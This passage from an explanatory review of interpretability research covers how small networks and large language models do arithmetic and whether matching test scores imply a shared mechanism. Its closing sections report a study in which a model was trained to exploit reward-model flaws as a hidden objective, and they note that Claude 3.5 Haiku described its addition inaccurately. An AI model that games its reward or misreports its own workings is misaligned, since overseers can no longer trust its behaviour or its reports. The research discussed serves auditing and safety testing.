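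Méloux and colleagues accept that their results from tiny networks may not carry over to large language models, but say that someone would have to show why. Early results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

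Whether a structural difference between circuits matters depends on whether the circuits do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. The paper's own circuits, from different but defensible choices of analysis, were not functionally interchangeable.

### Compact proofs

Circuit tests are permissive partly because researchers can delete whatever their explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test, the compact proofs that Wu and colleagues later applied to group multiplication. To guarantee a minimum accuracy, researchers assume that the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible, instead of deleting them.

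An explanation then gets two scores, the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the model's real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of the explanation's simplicity and accuracy. Both scores are necessary because checking every input gives a perfect bound without requiring any understanding, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is short but useless.

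Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63, about 17 million possible sequences, and output the largest. The networks have one attention head and no ReLU layer, and they work in two steps.

1. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets the most.
2. It copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, which gives the largest number the highest logit.

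The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of this explanation. One proof relies on the fact that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences, made up of the original sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. The table gives averages over all 151 networks.

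| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. A network that had memorized its answers at random should not allow this reduction, because each answer would need its own check.

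The bound also reflects how well an explanation fits a particular network. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, with larger numbers getting more attention. This pattern dominated in every network, but to different degrees, and the bound for a proof of the same length tended to be tighter when the pattern was more dominant. Gross and colleagues had worked out the explanation on one network, so its success on the others is also evidence that all 151 share an algorithm at this level of detail.

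But a poor bound does not prove that an explanation is wrong. The last two proofs in the table use the same explanation and about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other because it combines the worst cases more effectively. Two explanations can also be hard to rank if one gives a shorter proof and the other a tighter bound.

The main obstacle is noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that no explanation covers. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on that. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, which would make compact proofs harder to find for deeper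 networks.

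## How large language models do arithmetic

The networks in the earlier sections learned one task. A large language model learns addition from general text along with many other skills, and ordinary addition has no fixed modulus, so the model's method could be quite different. Researchers have examined how several models answer simple sums without writing out any working.

In most of these models, a small number is a single token, so "36+59=" is four tokens. The model keeps one vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The model computes the answer from the vector at the last token, the equals sign. The models alternate attention with blocks of hidden neurons called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which have the same function as the ReLU layer in the small transformers.

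### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its neurons are simpler.

They found that GPT-J represents a number a by a combination of

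a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the period, the distance after which numbers return to the same point on a circle. For example, 6, 16 and 26 share a point on the circle with period 10. The linear term a adds a straight line, which stretches the circle into a helix.

Circles are useful here because last digits wrap around, even though ordinary addition does not. On the period-10 circle, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position of every number that ends in 5. The longer period and the line contain information about the size of the sum.

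To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the altered sum. They then replaced the model's vector for the changed number with the vector their formula gives for the original number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original sum's answer.

| Replacement for the first number's vector | Rise in the right answer's logit |
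|---|---|
| The model's real vector | 8.34 |
| Helix with four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine largest principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86% of the real vector's effect. It does worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's number vectors contain structure that the helix does not capture.

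The researchers propose that the model then adds in four steps.

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

Only 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. About 1% of the neurons are enough for the model to answer 80% of the test sums when every other neuron stays at its average activity. Waves in a, b and a + b, fitted to the inputs of these neurons, gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

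Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the third step, which would distinguish a clock from a pizza. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. A helix for a + b does not show this, because the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly respond to separate waves in a and b, much like the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues found in both clock and pizza networks. The evidence that the model adds using circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the clock algorithm in particular.

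GPT-J's mistakes also fit a computation with circles. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so the last digit was usually right. Answers that were 10 too low were not more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as we would expect if GPT-J were failing to carry a 1. The researchers conclude that the fault is more likely to lie in step 4.

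They also suggest that GPT-J uses circles because neighboring numbers are far apart on a short-period circle, whereas on a straight line they are so close together that small errors change the answer. A line fits GPT-J's number vectors very closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gives the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets over 80% of them right.

### A bag of heuristics

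Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They argue that many neurons each apply a rough rule and that these rules together select the answer, without a general algorithm or memorized answers.

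When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, one active neuron is one that responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number or the result leaves a particular remainder after division. Each raises the logit of 158 a little, directly or through later layers. Few other answers have their logits raised by as many of these neurons.

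The researchers first identified which attention heads and MLPs matter by replacing their activity with their activity on other problems. When every other component was held at its average activity, this circuit preserved an average of 96% of the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit and to a baseline with every component held at its average. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep that share high. Which neurons matter depends partly on the operation, since about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the other three.

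They then compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that fit a given rule. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they counted the neuron as following that rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which had been 95%, by an average of 29% on problems that fit the rule and by less on other problems. The model still answered most problems correctly because each problem fits several rules. Deleting neurons from all the rules that fit a problem lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons from other rules.

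Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of these neurons than problems it got right, so missing rules do not explain its mistakes. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, but the study does not explain why. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at activity patterns, so a different list could have led to a different classification.

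Researchers examined Pythia's saved training checkpoints for a change of solution like the one in grokking, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules found in the final model appeared gradually, and at every stage deleting the neurons that matched them badly damaged accuracy. There was no evidence that a general algorithm replaced the rules or that the rules replaced a general algorithm, although an earlier solution could have disappeared before step 23,000.

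### Two paths and a different explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer while the other works out its last digit, and neither has to carry a 1. In the last-digit path, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate is 92 and is off by less than 5, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

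The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs whose features are easier to interpret than neurons, then graph how those features affect one another on a particular prompt. They can check the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. The method describes individual sums in detail, but it doesn't give a share of all sums comparable to the 75% or 96% above. The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, and the substitute only approximates the original MLPs.

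When asked how it had added the two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. That method gives the right answer, but Anthropic found a different one in the model's activity. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. A model can write such an explanation without any access to the steps that produced its answer.

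### The same neurons for sums and months

Calendar questions seem to match the small-network results better, because months repeat with a modulus of 12. Earlier research had also found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles. A model might plausibly work out "six months after August" by moving around the circle of months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The month circle is present at the token for August. The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

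The main evidence comes from a form of causal abstraction. The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the model's activity (at most 8 for months) that carries one quantity, such as the starting month. They then swapped the activity along those directions between questions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the offset changed the answer as predicted over 95% of the time. After this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result could be swapped instead.

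They then moved results between kinds of question. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into any question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both forms, the predicted number appeared in over 60% of cases, and the answer was never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but inserting them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet taken the remainder after dividing by 12.

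When the model got a question about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", moving its intermediate result into an addition problem gave the right total 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They chose the neurons whose outputs overlapped most with the directions for the sum. The table shows the model's accuracy after they set either these neurons or the rest of the layer's MLP to zero. The questions about weekdays, months and hours use offsets of up to one full cycle.

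| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons active in this MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These figures do not mean that 28 neurons do all the adding, because every other layer stayed intact, including those that deliver the inputs and those that turn the sum into an answer. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model has other ways to reach some answers. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods when selecting the 28.

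The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Together, the neurons in each group produce an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 groups both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or 10. The period-2 group has two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing only these two made the model give more probability to neighboring numbers of the wrong parity.

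Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two signals, unlike the ReLU neurons in small networks. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. An MLP with such neurons can multiply information about the two inputs, as the clock requires, without relying on attention to do it. In ordinary addition, however, both signals depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so it is unclear whether the neurons follow the clock's formula.

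The wave account also has gaps. The researchers could change the model's answers about months with directions they had found using only addition problems, but they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal. Even then, the method largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The researchers did not study how the model converts 14 to February.

Shared neurons also appear in a much smaller network. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "b = 17, b + 19". Attention looked up the letter's value, and a single MLP did the addition whether the question contained letters or only numbers. Tested separately on plain numbers, the MLP was 99.94% accurate. Its neurons closely matched the simple neurons of other small networks.

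### Comparing the accounts on the same models

The studies overlap enough to separate some differences between models from differences between explanations.

| Model | Released | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | Kantamneni and Tegmark; Nikankin and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | Kantamneni and Tegmark; Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 2024 | Nikankin and colleagues |
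| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | Kantamneni and Tegmark; Feucht and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | Anthropic |

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia, so differences between models can't explain why one found an algorithm there and the other a bag of heuristics. The teams agree that a few attention heads copy the numbers and later MLPs compute the answer, but they disagree about what the neurons in those MLPs do.

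Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron whose activity follows a wave with period 10 is most active for sums with a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as following a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit its activity with a wave. The findings that 91% of neurons follow rules and that waves preserve 75% of performance can therefore be about many of the same neurons. The roughness of each neuron doesn't rule out an algorithm either, since such errors cancel in the pizza networks of Yip and colleagues.

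Some of the disagreement between the two studies is real. A wave with period 100 that is high from 150 to 180 would also be high from 250 to 280, so a neuron that responds only to the first range doesn't match a single wave of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of a more complex mechanism, and their evidence covers larger numbers and three more operations. Settling the matter for addition would require showing that one formula predicts how the neurons' contributions combine, including on sums that the model gets wrong, which neither study does.

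Anthropic's two paths fit both descriptions. The last digit can come from short periods or rules about remainders, and the rough size can come from long periods, the line or rules about ranges. The feature for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a memorized table than a wave. This could be a difference between Claude and the other models, or it could come from the method, since a substitute network built from easily interpreted features might divide one smooth wave into several narrow pieces.

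Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. They thought Llama's multiplying neurons might allow other algorithms. Feucht and colleagues later found waves in the same Llama model with the helix's four periods and two more, 20 and 50. The absence of these two periods from the helix may account for part of its poorer fit, though nobody has tested this.

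The neuron counts in the two Llama studies are also compatible. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers of Llama 3 8B because they held the other neurons in those layers at their average activity. Feucht and colleagues restricted only one layer, so the other layers could still contribute to the computation.

A model may also use several methods for one sum. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally produce outputs through parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and often don't depend on any particular one. The deletion experiments are consistent with this, since removing one group of neurons lowers accuracy, but rarely to zero. But almost any mixture of waves and rules could fit this view, so researchers still have to measure how much each contributes.

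These language models therefore resemble the small networks in part. Both represent numbers on circles and combine many imprecise neurons to identify the answer. But small networks trained on modular addition settle on frequencies that vary with their random starting weights, while these language models mostly use periods that suit decimal numbers. Llama-3.1-8B uses these periods even for months, where a circle of 12 is available.

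As of October 2026, GPT-J is five years old, and even the newest of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are about two. The results also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Gemma-2-9B, for example, splits them into single digits, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits. The experiments mostly cover short problems with one-token answers, and they do not show how current models add long numbers or work through problems in writing.

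## What behavior can and cannot show about mechanism in large models

Working out how a large language model answers even one kind of question is slow, so people often reason from test scores instead. But equal scores do not guarantee that two models, or a small and a large version of one model, work the same way. In modular addition, a network that adds its two embeddings and a network that concatenates them can both answer every question correctly, although the first loses the order of the inputs in its first layer and the second keeps it. Models that score alike could still work alike most of the time.

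### How much a matching score is worth

Bayes' rule describes how far a matching score should change the odds that two models share a mechanism:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if they share a mechanism) / (chance of a match if they don't).

Suppose that, before the test, two models are as likely to share a mechanism as not, and that models with the same mechanism would score within one percentage point of each other 95% of the time. If the two models' scores are that close, the probability that they share a mechanism depends on how often models with different mechanisms would also score that close.

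| Chance of a match with different mechanisms | Ratio | Probability of a shared mechanism after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% |

The first row describes a test that almost any competent mechanism would pass. Ten such tests would raise the probability only to 63%, even if their results were independent, which is unlikely for benchmarks with similar questions. About 42 of them would provide as much evidence as a single test like the one in the last row.

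Matching accuracy sometimes provides no evidence that two networks use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks with 100% held-out accuracy, so any two they compared were certain to match, whether or not they used the same algorithm. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the match did not change the odds of a shared algorithm.

The prior probability that two models share a mechanism depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Two models are more likely to share a general strategy than a particular set of attention heads, so given the same matching score, a shared strategy can be probable even when a shared circuit is improbable.

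Small differences in score are also weak evidence, because they can be noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on recognizing paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy on such questions was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from which questions happened to be in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences in accuracy between runs.

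### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence against the inference in language models comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a final classifier and the order of the training examples.

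Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same source, a dataset called MNLI. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. A model that relies on it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. There were about 1,000 examples of each type, so chance could account for only a few percentage points of that range.

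The copies had matched on individual examples as well as in total score. On MNLI, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would agree on at most 73%. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong. This agreement still did not show which copies would fail on the swaps, because copies that used the shortcut and copies that attended to word order would give the same answers to most ordinary examples.

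HANS is also a test of behavior, so a low score suggests a shortcut without showing how the model carries it out. Juneja and colleagues (2022) later examined the models' *loss landscape*, in which every setting of the weights has a height equal to its loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that failed on word overlap and the copies that did relatively well lie in separate basins. Grouping the copies by basin gives almost the same division as grouping them by HANS score. The difference in behavior therefore corresponds to a difference in the weights, though the basins do not identify the two algorithms.

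Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found similar variety inside a single trained BERT. In each of 12 randomized runs, they removed half of the model's attention heads and MLP layers, choosing which to remove so that the rest still imitated the full model. All 12 pruned models stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI. On one type of HANS example, in which "if the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

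The same nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork left after pruning, including those that were pruned more harshly and failed on almost all of HANS. The good and bad subnetworks therefore overlapped, unlike the separate memorizing and generalizing circuits that Merrill and colleagues found in a small network. Four of the nine heads attended to words that occur in both sentences. The full model did much worse on HANS when Bhaskar and colleagues removed the nine heads one at a time, so the heads behind the shortcut also support the better solution. The smallest subnetwork that could match the model on HANS grew as the model learned to generalize, whereas in grokking it shrinks.

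In this BERT, the better solution uses the same attention heads as the shortcut, plus others. Nobody has tested whether McCoy's copies differ in the same way. If they do, a failing copy and a successful one would share part of a mechanism.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but differ elsewhere. They contrast this with flaws that come from the training data. In one set of photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Every network trained on those photographs should have that flaw. A flaw due to underspecification depends instead on the random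 seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Even on ordinary images, two copies disagreed about 16% of the time.

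Medical models showed similar effects, though the strength of the evidence varied. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images did not easily explain this. Copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type, but noise could explain the variation in three of the four groups tested.

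*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of random seeds on language models trained from scratch. It combined 45 new training runs with five existing ones, giving ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two runs at the largest size whose training loss had spiked. But they agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with Cohen's kappa settling near 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

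Van der Wal and colleagues describe the models' internal representations as stable because simple classifiers could extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well whatever the seed. This shows that the models contain the information, but two models could store it differently or use it for different purposes. Some of the matching scores also mean little, because no model did better than guessing on the harder benchmarks.

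### Circuits that persist across training and size

The evidence for convergence is more direct, though it covers fewer tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used four simple tasks and examined the algorithm most closely in one, where the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model with 160 million weights does this in three steps.

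1. Early heads pick up that one of the names has already been repeated.
2. Other heads pass this on, which steers later heads toward the name that occurred once.
3. *Name-mover heads* copy that name to the output, while *copy-suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated one.

To test whether the algorithm persisted through training, the researchers disabled the heads chosen for each of its steps and compared the damage with that from disabling everything that could affect the step. At checkpoints after the circuit formed, these heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the algorithm's last step. The percentages were also high in the larger models.

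The heads changed during training. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model kept its performance because other heads took over. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. These models therefore seem to share an algorithm at the level of the three steps but implement it with different circuits.

This makes it more likely that two models in the same family share an algorithm when both do a simple task well. Pythia is a favorable case, though, because all its models have a similar design and the same training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms. Families already differ somewhat on this task. Copy-suppression heads worked against the right answer in GPT-2, where other researchers first studied the task, but they help in Pythia.

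The measurements show that the three steps matter, but they don't rule out other ways for the model to reach the answer. In a 2026 study that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task by itself, penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier searches. They found several circuits with little overlap. Whenever they excluded one of three connections that had looked essential, they found another circuit that could perform the task.

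### Similar representations

Huh and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim about convergence, the *platonic representation hypothesis*. They proposed that models converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or learn from images instead of text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested whether different models place the same data points close together. For example, if one model's vectors for a cat and a tiger are neighbors, the other model's should be too.

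*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two faults in comparisons of representations across models. The score that two unrelated representations would get by chance depends on their width, and reporting the best match between any two layers gives deeper models more chances to score high. Correcting for both removes most of the evidence that whole representations grow more alike, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbors but not in how far apart those items are.

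The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over many layers can by itself remove the trend in global similarity, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question. As of October 2026, there is reasonable evidence that larger models represent more of the same items as close neighbors, but no settled evidence on whether their overall geometry also becomes more similar.

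Even complete agreement would not establish a shared algorithm, since a clock and a pizza can start from identical embeddings.

Two networks can also use the same algorithm but have low neighbor agreement. With p = 59, the nearest neighbors of 0 are 1 and 58 on the circle with frequency 1, but 7 and 52 on the circle with frequency 17. If one pizza network used the first circle and another used the second, every number would have different nearest neighbors in the two networks, even though both followed the same steps.

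### From small networks to large ones

Small networks may be weak evidence about language models, because each learns one task with a few thousand possible questions, and researchers sometimes choose the architecture to produce a contrast. Rates from such experiments do not transfer, so finding that half of a group of small networks learned one algorithm would give no reason to expect the same split among language models. Queloz and Beckmann treat results from smaller models as proofs of possibility, and the results can support little more than that.

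Researchers can always ask a language model new questions, unlike a modular addition network, and some of the answers may distinguish between two mechanisms, as they did with HANS. Behavior can therefore reveal more about a large model than about a small one, if someone thinks of the right questions.

It is less clear whether broad training data narrow the choice of solutions. A mechanism that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, which should exclude some shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann cite several proposed reasons why larger networks might find more general solutions. For instance, simple solutions may occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings, and extra capacity may let a network learn rare tasks that a smaller one does not. In the permutation experiments of Li, Guo and Andreas, pretraining on text made one algorithm more common but did not always exclude the other.

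But a large model also has room for several solutions at once. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* raises the concern that if small networks learned unrelated circuits for one task, a language model might contain many such circuits for each of its tasks, and the number of combinations could make them very hard to identify. The paper rejects the premise that the circuits are unrelated in the case of clock and pizza, which removes one reason for concern, but the overlapping and alternative circuits in GPT-2 remain a separate reason.

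D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers provide a rough test. Besides the 50 ResNets, the team studied 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies, both in percent. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
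|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was more accurate on every set, and its copies differed less than the ResNets on pixelated images and slightly less on images with changed brightness. On the other three unusual sets, the BiT copies differed more, even though all 30 had started from the same pretrained weights. Part of the increase may be due to BiT's higher accuracy, since classifiers with 9% accuracy have little room to differ. Still, the results do not support the idea that more data and a larger model reliably lead every copy to the same solution. McCoy and colleagues' BERTs also shared all their pretraining and still diverged.

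### Differences that never change an answer

A hidden difference in mechanism is harmless if it never changes an answer, as with a fixed model that only receives inputs someone has already tested. Large models rarely meet these conditions, because people give them new inputs, compress them and train them further.

The most common problem is that a model's accuracy on the inputs tested may not carry over to new ones. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-2 to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative. In the training data, some actors' names tended to appear in positive reviews and others in negative ones. The model classified reviews reliably, but some attention heads used the names to push it toward an answer before it had processed the whole review. Swapping in an actor linked to the opposite judgment often reversed the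 answer. A model that judged reviews by their content could have had the same score on the original reviews, and the difference would have appeared only when someone changed the names.

Damaging networks or training them further can also expose differences between them. The distributed addition circuits of Sager and colleagues survived the loss of more neurons than the concentrated ones, but took about twice as long to learn subtraction. In the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, more training on less data destroyed a rule that had worked perfectly. Compressing a language model or adapting it to a new purpose makes the same general kinds of change. Bhaskar and colleagues' pruned BERTs show that such a change can preserve a model's ordinary test score while ruining its answers on other inputs.

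A model's errors can also mislead us about what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns but did much worse when they forced frequent detours. They concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and André Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activity. They attribute the errors to the model marking the taxi's position on the map too weakly on unfamiliar routes. The finding comes from their own forthcoming paper and has not yet been independently confirmed.

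Both teams agree that the taxi model was unreliable on detours, but they disagree about the cause. The cause affects the remedy, because a model without a map would need to learn one, while a model that has a map but loses track of its position might only need further training in how to use it.

### A hidden objective

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, depends on a similar inference. Developers see a model behave well and want to know whether it will keep doing so. But the model could behave well because it generally tends to help people, or because it tends to produce whatever earns a high rating. Both tendencies would produce the same behavior wherever good answers earn high ratings.

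In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model a tendency of the second kind. They taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about.

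This last result distinguishes a general tendency to do what reward models favor from a separate habit for each flaw used in training. Only the general tendency predicts that the model would also exploit other flaws. Both explanations predict the same behavior on the flaws used in training, so testing only those flaws could not have distinguished them.

The researchers could run the decisive test because they had planted the objective. They also asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal features and prompting it in unusual ways. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the additional access helped, and prompting also contributed to the successful audits. A planted objective may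 also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. But the experiment shows that a model can act helpfully in most conversations while its occasional oddities stem from a single unwanted tendency.

### Steady behavior across model generations

Developers regularly replace their models and test each new one. Even if a new model gets the same results as the old one, its internals may differ, and what researchers learned about the old model may no longer apply.

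The selection effect in modular addition also arises in large models. If a developer keeps adjusting each new model until it passes a fixed set of safety tests, every released model will pass, whether its mechanism is old or new. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the mechanism is unchanged. Tests that the developer did not use during development are more informative, especially if a plausible rival mechanism would fail them.

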